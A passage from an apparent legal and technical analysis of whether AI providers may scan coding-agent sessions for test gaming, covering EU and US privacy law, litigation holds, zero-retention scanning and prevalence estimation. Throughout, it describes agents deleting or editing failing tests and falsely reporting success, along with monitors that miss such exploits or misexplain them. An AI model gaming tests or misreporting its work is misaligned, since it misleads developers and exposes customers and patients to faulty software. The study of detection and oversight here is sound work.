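3. The controller weighs the interest against the rights and interests of the people in the data, including what they could reasonably expect and what the controller does to reduce the effect on them.

The opinion leaves out several matters that arise with coding transcripts, including sensitive data, compatibility of purposes and impact assessments.

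One argument for safety monitoring is that it can protect people outside the session. A developer who believes an agent's false test report won't complain, and the faulty code may then charge customers the wrong amount or expose their records. Article 6(1)(f) lets a controller rely on the interests of third parties, so those customers' interests count in favour of the scan as well as against it. The recitals also recognise network and information security as a legitimate interest. The provider is often the only party that can compare sessions across customers, and benchmark results don't establish how often agents game tests in real work. The scan also examines the agent's conduct rather than the person's. If software reads the transcript, outputs a label such as "edited test, severe" and keeps no text, it is hard to identify a harm to the customer with the wheelchair.

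However, the customer who bought a sofa has no relationship with Anthropic and no reason to expect its software to read a note about their health for Anthropic's own purposes. The EDPB warns in its opinion that telling people about a use doesn't by itself mean they could reasonably expect it. "Safety" can also cover many purposes, and monitoring for it gives a provider a better product to sell. In Meta v Bundeskartellamt (2023), the Court of Justice accepted that improving a product might be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh the rights of Facebook's users, given the scale of the processing and its effect on them. A label about the agent can also become information about the developer if somebody links it to an account name. There may be less intrusive ways to learn the same thing, such as studying volunteers, public projects or staged sessions.

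Necessity depends largely on whether those alternatives would work, which differs between counting and training. Volunteers may not behave like other users, so their sessions can't replace a random sample for measuring a rate. There is therefore a good case that an automated count that keeps no text is necessary, and its effect on people is small. Training a detector requires varied examples rather than a representative sample. Volunteers, public code and artificial sessions can supply many of these, so it is much harder to argue that training on other customers' transcripts is necessary. Human review is also hard to justify unless the provider limits it to a small sample for checking the software's errors.

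### Other people's records and sensitive details

Article 14 requires a controller that obtained data indirectly to inform the people concerned, normally within a month. It makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, especially for research and statistics. The controller must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information. Extracting 200 customers' addresses from a transcript to write to them would make the scan more intrusive, so a public notice seems better.

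The wheelchair note is a harder problem. Article 9 bans processing special categories of data, such as those about health, religion or trade-union membership, unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. In Meta v Bundeskartellamt, the Court added that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. On a strict reading, one delivery note could block a scan of the entire transcript.

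The Higher Regional Court of Cologne was more lenient in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It reasoned that the ban may apply to sensitive details about third parties only once the person concerned asks for their removal. But this was an interim ruling about material that users had made public, and the retailer's customers never published their delivery notes.

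Article 9 allows an exception for research and statistics where EU or national law provides for it. Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act permits such processing without consent if it is necessary and the controller's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. A provider that runs the scan outside Germany may not be able to rely on that section. Removing free-text notes before the scan is more dependable. The notes are not needed in this case, since the edited test and the calculation of the charge are enough to show what the agent did.

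### Limits on the way the scan runs

Under data minimisation, a controller may use only the data its purpose requires. For the Hamburg session, that means the developer's instruction, the changes to the code and tests, the test output and the final message. The scan can skip the customer file unless the accusation depends on it. The controller could also replace each name consistently with an invented one, which would preserve most of the evidence. The EDPB's opinion lists this among the measures that can decide the balancing test in a controller's favour.

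The scan itself can easily meet storage limits because it can finish long before the 30 days run out. The limits are harder to meet when someone wants to keep flagged transcripts to check the results. A controller could justify keeping a small sample for a few weeks to estimate the error rate, but would need a separate reason to build a permanent collection.

Under Article 21, people can object, for reasons specific to their situation, to processing based on legitimate interests. The controller must then stop unless it has compelling grounds. A developer could use this right fairly easily, but a furniture customer would first have to know about the scan, and a provider that had removed the names might be unable to find the right record. Under Article 11, a controller need not keep identifying details merely to handle such requests. The EDPB suggests offering an unconditional opt-out from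 the start. For business sessions, the most sensible form would be a setting for the business customer's administrator.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk. EU regulators list nine warning signs in their guidance and generally expect an assessment when two are present. A scan of real sessions could show several, including large scale, new technology, sensitive data, and data about employees, whom the regulators consider vulnerable because they depend on their employer. The controller must carry out the assessment, and a processor must help.

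Article 89 adds conditions for research and statistics. The controller must use data that identify nobody if the work can be done with them, and otherwise pseudonymised data if those are adequate. EU or national law may limit some individual rights, including the right to object, where exercising them would seriously impair the work. A research team still needs a legal ground from Article 6, because Article 89 does not provide one.

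### The three purposes in the Hamburg case

The table gives the likely answers for Anthropic under its standard commercial terms.

| | Enforcing the usage policy | Counting test gaming | Training a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the retailer's instructions? | Arguably, since the policy is part of the arrangement | Not clearly | No, unless the retailer opts in |
| Compatible with the original purpose? | Probably, if limited to signs of misuse | Yes, as statistics with safeguards | Doubtful |
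| Ground if Anthropic is the controller | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests, with a good case for necessity | Legitimate interests, with a weak case for necessity |
| Sensitive notes | Hard to filter, since misuse may be anywhere | Remove before the scan | Remove or replace before training |
| Result | Lawful in principle, but doesn't cover the edited test | Lawful with the retailer's written authorisation | Use volunteers' sessions instead |

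A classifier that enforces the usage policy may already read the whole Hamburg transcript, including the edited test. Adding another label to its output would serve a new purpose, even though the same software reads the same text. The retailer hasn't instructed that labelling, because neither the retailer nor its developer broke the policy.

The main thing missing for the count is paperwork. The retailer could sign a short authorisation that names the behaviour, the parts of the transcript the scan reads, the labels it keeps and its end date. Anthropic would then have to complete its own assessment and publish a notice.

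Contracts can also restrict training. An earlier version of Anthropic's commercial terms barred the company from training models on customer content from paid services, which would cover training a detector. The GDPR may still apply after training ends. Under the EDPB's opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from it is insignificant. A detector that outputs one of three labels reveals far less than a chatbot, but its developer would still have to document why that chance is insignificant. If the training was unlawful and the detector isn't anonymous, a regulator could question its later use.

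### Enforcement and appeals

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court in Rome, so the decision is weak authority. It still illustrates why a controller should choose and record its ground before it starts processing data.

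A dispute over Microsoft 365 is closer to the Hamburg case because it concerned a supplier's use of a business customer's data. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor found that the European Commission, as Microsoft's customer, had failed to specify which personal data Microsoft could collect and for which purposes. The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. In July 2025 the Supervisor closed its enforcement after the Commission tightened the contract and limited Microsoft to specified purposes. Because the Supervisor pursued the customer rather than the supplier, a retailer that signs vague monitoring terms may also have to answer for them.

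### The Digital Omnibus in December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing several of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the GDPR changes are not yet law. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, information would no longer be personal data for a controller that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI systems.

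Member states resisted both ideas. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor also objected to the new definition, which they thought would increase legal uncertainty. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that governments opposed Article 88c. Industry groups complained in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that mentioning legitimate interests only in a recital gave businesses too little certainty. Tar's *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026) reported that a compromise of 3 September then restored Article 88c.

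The Council of the EU, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, sets out its main points:

- A new Article 88bis would allow companies to process personal data for developing and operating AI on the basis of legitimate interests, with safeguards and a right to object.
- Sensitive data could remain in training data only incidentally. A company that found them would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties.
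- The definition of personal data would stay the same, but under a new Article 25a pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party unable to identify the person. Processors would always remain under the GDPR.

The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that Article 88bis would automatically treat AI companies' interests as overriding people's rights, and that its safeguards merely repeat existing duties. Cornelißen counters that companies would still have to balance the interests, because the article refers to Article 6(1)(f). That is the more natural reading, although a provision written for AI would probably make that test easier for them to pass. Accounts of the vote also conflict. noyb counts Germany among the supporters, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against.

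The European Parliament has not yet taken a position on the Digital Omnibus. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June, which MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes as largely preserving safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* notes that negotiations with the Council can start only after that. In LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a coalition of civil society groups, unions, researchers and companies urged lawmakers on 19 November not to weaken data protection in the name of simplification.

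If the Council's text became law, it would help most on consumer plans, where the provider is already the controller and mainly needs a secure legal ground. Another part of the Commission's proposal might help research teams. According to *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026), it would add the GDPR's first definition of scientific research, and a broad definition could cover some companies' studies of agent behaviour. Much less would change for the Hamburg retailer's sessions, because Anthropic would still be a processor and need the retailer's instruction or authorisation.

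## Checking communications, secrecy and US privacy law

The GDPR would probably allow Anthropic to count edited tests in the Hamburg retailer's sessions if the retailer authorised it in writing. Other laws may still forbid the scan, because they protect different people or restrict an earlier step, such as reading a file from the developer's laptop. Where the GDPR doesn't apply, as in much of the US, these laws and the contract are the main limits.

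### The EU's rules on communications and devices

Article 5(1) of the European Union's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002), usually called the ePrivacy Directive, requires member states to protect the confidentiality of communications by prohibiting anyone but the users from storing, intercepting or monitoring them without the consent of the users concerned. National law can make exceptions for purposes such as investigating crime, but a company's legitimate interests are not an exception.

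When many messaging and webmail services came under this rule, providers that voluntarily scanned messages for child sexual abuse material could no longer rely on a GDPR ground alone, so the EU had to pass a temporary exemption (Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati, 2026, *Europe's cookie law is really a law about surveillance*). The exemption covers only such material and the solicitation of children. If Article 5(1) applied to coding sessions, scanning them for edited tests would need the users' consent.

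The directive probably doesn't apply to an ordinary session. It protects information that parties exchange over a publicly available electronic communications service. Zwenne (2024), in *ePrivacy*, quotes the EU definition of such a service, which covers internet access, services that mainly convey signals, and "interpersonal" communications services. Only the last could plausibly describe Claude Code, but it means a service through which people exchange information with recipients they choose, and the Hamburg developer is exchanging text with software. Even if the developer were considered to be corresponding with Anthropic, Anthropic would be the recipient, and a recipient can read what people send it.

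The answer may change when an agent works inside a messaging service. If two colleagues discuss the failed test in a work chat and an agent follows the conversation there, Article 5(1) protects their exchange, and both would have to consent before anyone scans it. The case for protection is weaker for a message the developer has already received and pasted into a session, because nobody intercepts it in transit.

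Article 5(3) is much more likely to cover a coding agent. It requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or accesses information already there. No consent is needed if the access is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. The Court of Justice ruled in Planet49 (2019) that the provision applies whether or not the information is personal, so it covers source code that contains no personal data.

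When Claude Code runs on a laptop, it opens files and sends their contents to Anthropic. The agent has to read the calculation and its test to fix the delivery charges, so the exemption covers reading those files. It wouldn't cover Anthropic later retrieving saved transcripts from the laptop, or opening extra files to check the agent's report.

It is less clear whether the consent rule applies when a provider scans only text that the agent has already sent. The scan takes nothing more from the laptop, which suggests that only the GDPR governs it. However, EU regulators advised in 2012 that a cookie with several purposes is exempt from the consent rule only if each purpose would be exempt on its own. By analogy, a provider that reads a file both to repair the code and to study its agent would need consent for the study. The analogy is imperfect, because the agent would have sent the same file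 without the scan. A cautious provider would still ask for consent, or limit the study to agents that run on its own servers and read nothing from the user's device.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal could complicate this. Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati explain that it would move access to personal data on a device into the GDPR, while other information could stay under ePrivacy. An agent that ran `git log` and then opened the parser could fall under both regimes in one session. Consent would remain the general rule, with wider exceptions.

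### Federal law in the US

Suppose a software firm in Sacramento is building a booking system for a hospital. A test for double bookings fails, and the firm's coding agent deletes the test and reports success. The test database holds real patients' appointments.

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting the contents of electronic communications. Courts generally apply it only to interception during transmission, so a scan of stored transcripts should fall outside it. The Act might cover a scan of a live session, which would then need an exception.

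Consent is the more dependable exception. Under federal law, one party's consent is enough unless someone intercepts the communication in order to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). The model provider can also argue that it is a party, because the developer addresses prompts to its service.

The other exception covers equipment that a communications provider uses in the ordinary course of its business. In 2013, two federal judges in California interpreted it differently in cases against Google. The first required the interception to help transmit the message or be incidental to transmitting it, so she refused to dismiss a claim over scanning Gmail for advertising. The second accepted a wider range of customary business practices. Under the narrower reading, the exception would not cover searching a session for test gaming, because the session runs equally well without the search.

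The Stored Communications Act instead prohibits companies that offer communications or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents they store, unless an exception such as consent applies. It doesn't stop a company from reading what is on its own servers. If the Act covers AI providers, the Sacramento firm's provider could search its stored transcripts without violating it but would need consent to give the flagged ones to a university. The prohibition on disclosing contents wouldn't apply to a count of deleted tests alone.

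A coding agent fits the Act's remote computing category reasonably well, because the provider processes the customer's data on the customer's behalf. But the Act protects content in that category only if the provider has no authority to access it for purposes other than storage and processing. In 2024 a California appeal court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they used customers' content for their own business, and the state's supreme court agreed to review the decision. If that reasoning stands, a customer who authorises a provider to use transcripts for research could weaken the Act's protection for them.

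### California's wiretap and privacy statutes

The California Invasion of Privacy Act, the state's wiretap statute, requires consent from every party before an outsider reads a communication in transit. Plaintiffs can claim $5,000 per violation. A party can't eavesdrop on its own conversation, so the recent cases about AI vendors depend on whether the vendor is an outsider.

In Ambriz v. Google (2025), callers to companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued Google over software that analysed their calls. The judge let the case proceed because Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own models, whether or not it did so. In Taylor v. ConverseNow (2025), another judge allowed a claim that an AI vendor had used customers' phone orders to Domino's to improve its product. Both were early rulings on what the plaintiffs alleged, not findings that anyone broke the law. Other judges follow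 Graham v. Noom (2021), where the court compared a vendor that only records for its client to a tape recorder.

A developer who types into Claude Code is addressing Anthropic's service directly, so Anthropic is hard to call an outsider. The risk is greater when somebody else is writing. If the Sacramento firm connects the hospital's support chat to its agent, a patient's complaint about a double booking could start a session, and the patient may think that only the hospital is reading. Under the Ambriz test, a clause that lets the model provider study sessions for its own benefit might make the provider an outsider, even if it never runs a scan. The firm's consent wouldn't remove this risk, because the patient hasn't consented. Pierce Atwood's *Chat with Caution* recommends telling users within the chat that it is being recorded and getting their affirmative consent.

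Other states have similar statutes. Conroy, Hamann and Pardee write in *Cos. Must Address Growing Chatbot Class Action Risk* that a successful plaintiff in Massachusetts can recover at least $100 for each day of violation or $1,000, whichever is higher. But in 2024 Massachusetts's highest court refused to apply the state's 1968 statute to browsing on hospital websites, because the text did not clearly cover anything beyond communication between people. That reasoning would probably exclude most coding sessions too.

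Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), a service provider, roughly equivalent to a GDPR processor, may use personal information only for the business purposes in its contract, with a few exceptions. One exception lets it use the information internally to build or improve the services it provides to the business that hired it. For example, the regulations let an email marketing company study how people respond to a client's emails and offer the improved service to everyone, but the company may not use the client's mailing list for another business.

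Counting deleted tests to fix the agent resembles the permitted use in that example. Training a detector probably does too, if the detector doesn't reproduce anyone's details. California is therefore more permissive than the GDPR here, although a contract can still rule out both uses. The CCPA also exempts patient records that federal health privacy law already protects, so in the Sacramento session it would apply to the developers' names but not to the appointments.

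### Duties the customer owes to others

A customer can give away only rights that it has. Much of what coding agents read is subject to promises or legal duties to somebody else:

- Health data. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the hospital needs a contract with the software firm that limits what the firm does with patient records, and the firm needs a similar contract with the model provider. The second contract can't allow uses that the first forbids. If the hospital permits only work on the booking system, the firm can't authorise a study of the agent, or even let the provider de-identify the records for one.
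- Bank secrecy. Under Switzerland's Banking Act, employees and agents of a bank who intentionally disclose client information face up to three years in prison. If the test data are real accounts, the clients would have to release the bank from its duty. A reviewer at the provider who opened the transcript would be learning the secret. It is less clear that a purely automatic scan reveals it to anyone.
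- Legal privilege, which keeps lawyers' communications with clients out of court. A law firm might test a search tool on real client letters, but the privilege belongs to the client. Taylor Wessing's *Are conversations with AI chatbots privileged* (2024) explains that privilege depends on confidentiality, which a closed system is more likely to preserve. The New York City Bar Association also treats a provider's privacy terms as particularly important. A clause that permits human review could therefore help an opponent in court even if no reviewer ever looks.
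- Trade secrets. US and EU law protect them only while the holder takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. A customer's repository may include a supplier's code under an agreement that restricts who can see it and why, and the customer can't waive that agreement alone.
- Classified work. Access requires a security clearance, a need to know the information and an approved system. A commercial service without that approval shouldn't receive the session at all, so there would be nothing for it to scan. US export rules reach further, into unclassified defence work: letting a foreign engineer read controlled technical data can count as an export even inside the US.

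Section 203 of Germany's criminal code lets doctors, lawyers and others bound by professional secrecy share secrets with outside suppliers as far as the supplier's work requires. Repairing a clinic's software may require this, but it is much harder to argue that a study of how often the supplier's agent cheats does.

The provider usually can't tell from an account which of these duties apply. A scanning authorisation should therefore let the customer exclude particular repositories, and the customer has to check its own contracts before signing.

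### The New York Times preservation order

Even a provider that intends to delete transcripts may have to keep them. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations joined the litigation. They wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused a request to preserve everything, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

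On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output log data that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI had not said whether it would preserve the data. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June, Law360 reported.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the preservation order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and the API without zero data retention (ZDR). The order therefore affected companies running a coding agent through an ordinary OpenAI API key, and transcripts they expected to be deleted after 30 days stayed on legal hold. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API traffic under ZDR were exempt, although the court did not confirm the Enterprise exemption until a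 hearing on 27 May. ZDR customers were more secure because OpenAI held none of their content to preserve.

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), agreed by both sides and signed in October, ended OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve logs, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains, wherever the users were. According to OpenAI, the remaining data dated from April to September 2025, and only a small, audited legal and security team could access it. In October 2025 it said it would not hand this data over "at this time".

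The plaintiffs obtained other logs. They had asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million, according to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026). OpenAI then proposed to hand over only conversations involving the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected this in November 2025, and Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but thought the smaller sample, de-identification and a protective order were adequate safeguards. He also distinguished the users from people whose phones had been tapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

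Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (March 2026) reported that Wang had ordered the production of another 88 million logs. That brought the total to 108 million de-identified conversations. Christakis's *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) gives the same total. Removing personal details would still leave a company's source code readable.

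In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs and concealing its search tools for two years, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the allegations "blatantly false" and reports that it accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case. The parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question as of 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

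The case is relevant to customers of the Sacramento firm's provider because a promise to delete users' data didn't protect it. The case had nothing to do with coding agents or with most of the people whose chats the court ordered OpenAI to produce. Keeping flagged transcripts for a study of test gaming, or even only the results, would add to the data a court could order disclosed. If a double booking harmed a patient, for example, the patient's lawyer would want a record showing that the agent had deleted the test for double bookings.

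## Scanning a session as it runs without keeping it

A provider that stores no transcripts has none to hand over in a lawsuit, but it can still scan a session while the session runs. The text has to be in memory for the model to answer a request, so a classifier can examine it before the provider discards it. The provider then keeps only a count or a safety signal, which is a short label such as "deleted test, severe". Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions of zero data retention (ZDR) allow this.

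### From request to label

Suppose the Sacramento firm works under ZDR and the hospital has agreed to a scan. The agent deletes the test for double bookings and reports success. The scan has four steps:

1. The agent program sends the provider a request. If the provider keeps nothing between requests, the program has to resend the conversation each time, so the request includes the developer's instruction, the files the agent has read and the output of its commands.
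2. A classifier examines the request and the model's reply, either while the model is writing or just afterwards.
3. The classifier outputs a label or a score, which the provider records or adds to a total.
4. The provider deletes the request and the reply.

Deletion may take a little longer than this suggests. Successive requests in a session begin with the same text, so providers cache the model's intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them. Anthropic holds this cache in memory and deletes it promptly after it expires. OpenAI may keep an encrypted version for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model. A reviewer couldn't open either cache and read the session.

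For the second step, a provider could have another language model read everything, but that takes time and computing power. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the coding model's internal states, which are numbers it already computes as it writes. Small classifiers turn these numbers into a score for shortcut behaviour. Combined with simple checks of the finished code and tests, the method added about 8 milliseconds and caught 99% of shortcuts while flagging 1% of honest attempts.

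Jiang and colleagues trained their detector on public programming problems, so a provider could build one like it without customer transcripts. But they evaluated it on small models that worked for at most three turns, mostly under instructions to pass the tests by any means necessary. They didn't measure its accuracy in deployed agents. A tool vendor that sends requests to another company's model can't use this method because it never receives the model's internal states.

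### What Anthropic and OpenAI keep

Anthropic doesn't specify whether the classifier results it keeps under ZDR include the account, the time or an explanation as well as a score.

OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs normally contain customer content and metadata derived from it, "such as classifier outputs". ZDR removes the customer content from these logs, but OpenAI doesn't promise to remove the metadata. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) indicates that when the company's existing safety systems detect a risk, they send OpenAI a signal about the type of activity. Classifier outputs may also leave the region where a customer has chosen to store its content, because OpenAI's data residency controls don't cover metadata that contains no customer content. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether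 "zero retention" includes metadata and safety signals.

OpenAI's Enterprise Privacy page allows classification for more than policy enforcement. Its July 2026 wording, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Automated Content Classification of Business Data*, lets OpenAI run any business data through classifiers, "including to better understand how our services are used". Counting the tests an agent deletes fits that purpose much better than it fits enforcing a usage policy, though a customer could object that the count measures how the agent behaves rather than how people use it.

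A scan in memory is still processing under the GDPR, so a business customer's instructions must cover it even if the provider stores nothing.

### One label per session or only totals

A label can reveal something about a customer even though it contains no code. If the provider's records show 14 "deleted test, severe" labels for the Sacramento firm in the week before it delivered the booking system, anyone who obtains the records learns that the software may be unreliable. If only one developer worked that week, the labels also identify that developer.

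Enforcement requires this link to a customer. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels receives an error and a warning email, and can lose access to the model if the requests continue. Customers can also send a stable identifier for each of their own users, so that OpenAI can block one person rather than the whole organisation. Measuring how often an agent games tests doesn't require the link, so the provider could keep only the number of sessions scanned and flagged for each model version and week.

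A provider that keeps only totals has to choose the categories in advance, and it can't discover later that one customer produced half the flags. It also can't apply a stricter threshold to old sessions unless it has kept the number of sessions in each range of scores. If only one customer falls into a category, the total describes that customer, so each published category needs a minimum number of customers.

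Even counting the sessions in which an agent deletes a test is awkward under zero data retention (ZDR). Later requests in a session may repeat the deletion as part of the conversation, so a scan that judges each full request could count one deletion dozens of times. The provider could judge only the newest action, but it would need the earlier instruction to know whether the user had asked for the deletion. It could instead keep a temporary session number and a note that it has already counted the session, but it would still have to guess when the session is over, since the developer may return after a break.

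A reasonable compromise is for the provider to send each label to the customer with the model's reply and keep only totals. The customer can then compare the label with its own copy of the session.

### What nobody can check afterwards

Without the transcript, nobody at the provider can tell whether a flag was right. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) had agents reconcile delivery orders, with a visible score for the share completed. An agent could raise the score dishonestly, for example by removing unfinished orders from the list. Monitors had to judge such exploits, including one their instructions didn't name, in which the agent added extra orders to the list and completed those.

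In the main test of this exploit, a small monitor with the full log flagged all 25 padded lists and none of 25 similar-looking honest runs, but its explanations described things that hadn't happened. A more capable monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, usually described the padding correctly but flagged none of the 25 padded lists. A provider that kept only the labels would have trusted the small monitor without seeing that its explanations were false, and would have discarded the more capable monitor's correct descriptions.

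The small monitor also had trouble distinguishing honest failures from exploits. With one set of instructions, it caught 13 of 14 attempts at the known exploits but also flagged 20 of 35 agents that had simply failed. With different instructions, it flagged none of the 35 but caught only 4 of the 14 attempts. The samples are small, but a monitor could easily make the same mistake when an agent makes a clumsy but honest change to a test.

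Sometimes the transcript doesn't contain enough evidence. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model that saw only the task, the transcript and the outcome missed 65% of reward hacks and flagged 62.5% of legitimate runs, which is worse than guessing. Those runs came from benchmarks, where success partly depends on a grader that the transcript doesn't show. Hacks that are plainly visible in the transcript, such as deleting a test, should be easier to recognise.

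A live scan may have access to even less than the full transcript. OpenAI says its existing ZDR-compatible safety systems evaluate each interaction separately. But an agent might delete a test in one request and claim success much later, after the agent program has replaced the early conversation with a summary, or a subagent might delete the test in a separate conversation. Linking requests or whole sessions requires somebody to store content, which OpenAI's newer design leaves to the customer. Longer transcripts can also make monitors less reliable. Martin and Roger (2026), whom Kezendirane cites, found that monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

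Deletion also makes the detector harder to improve because its developers lose the examples they need, such as sessions in which it flagged a legitimate test edit.

### Correcting the count

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when test gaming is rare. In a hypothetical example, a provider scans one million sessions, and the agent games tests in 1% of them. The detector catches 80% of those sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

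| | Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test gaming | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| No test gaming | 990,000 | 19,800 | 970,200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 27,800 | 972,200 |

Of the 27,800 flags, 8,000 (29%) are correct. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for this share, which medical researchers use to interpret imperfect tests.

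The flagged rate, 2.78%, is nearly three times the true rate. But a provider that knows the detector's error rates can correct it without reading a single flagged session. Flags come from two sources:

flagged rate = detection rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives in this way:

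true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Here that is (2.78% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or 0.78% / 78%, which returns 1%.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. Suppose the provider measured the 2% false positive rate on sessions it was allowed to read, but the detector wrongly flags 2.5% of honest sessions on unseen ZDR code. It then flags 32,750 sessions, or 3.275%. Subtracting 2% and dividing by 78% gives 1.63%, so an error of half a percentage point inflates the estimate by almost two thirds. If the agent never gamed a test, the same error would still produce an estimate of 0.64%. If the real false positive rate were 1%, the estimate would be negative.

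Errors in the detection rate matter less here, because honest sessions outnumber the others 99 to 1. If the detector actually caught 60% of those other sessions instead of 80%, and the false positive rate stayed at 2%, the estimate would fall to 0.74%.

A shift in false positives of this size is quite plausible. Jiang and colleagues removed the words "by any means necessary" from the agent's instructions and left several detectors at thresholds that had flagged 1% of honest attempts. When the agent could edit the tests, the detectors flagged 1.5% to 3.0% of honest attempts. In a version with read-only tests, where the researchers also removed explicit permission to hard-code answers, they flagged 0.1% to 0.4%. The rates shifted even though the programming problems hadn't changed. Sessions on a bank's private code probably differ from the sessions a provider is allowed to read by much more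 than a few sentences of instructions.

The formula fails when the detection rate equals the false positive rate, because a flag then carries no information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the correction also becomes unstable when the two rates are close. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in agents handling transactions, and concluded that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge reveals almost nothing about the true rate.

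### Measuring errors on code nobody may read

The usual remedy is calibration, in which people label a set of sessions and the provider compares their labels with the detector's to correct for the detector's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) combines this correction with a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty in the calibration. A provider could calibrate on volunteers' sessions or its own, but *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* stresses that the correction needs unbiased accuracy estimates for the application at hand. Labeling other people's code cannot establish that the estimates are unbiased for ZDR code.

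Calibration also requires reading many sessions. With 1,000 honest sessions, the margin of error on a 2% false positive rate is about ±0.9 percentage points. Dividing by 78% raises that to 1.1 points in the final estimate, which is more than the true rate in the example. Narrowing the margin on the false positive rate to ±0.25 points would take about 12,000 honest sessions. Scanning more customer sessions wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the calibration.

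Synthetic tests avoid using customers' data. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) inserted artificial reward-hacking commands into real agent transcripts and asked models to find them. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of hacks found with the share of flags that were correct. A provider could run similar sessions through its live scan from a test account. This would show how well the scan detects hacks its staff thought of, but would reveal little about unfamiliar exploits or false alarms on customers' code.

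Asking customers to confirm a random sample of flags works better, because they can read their own sessions. If customers check 200 of the 32,750 flags in the example and find 49 correct, that implies about 8,000 correct flags overall. Dividing by the 80% detection rate gives roughly 10,000 gamed sessions, or 1%, with a margin from about 0.8% to 1.2%. This method doesn't need the false positive rate, so it avoids the mistake that produced the 1.63% figure. Customers would return only "right" or "wrong" for each flag, so they wouldn't have to share any code.

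This still depends on the detection rate. Customers could look for missed cases among unflagged sessions, but in the example they would have to read nearly 500 to find one. They would also need to keep their own transcripts long enough to check, and the customers who reply may not be typical. Some might call a deleted test harmless to avoid reopening work they had already delivered.

### Whether providers already scan for test gaming

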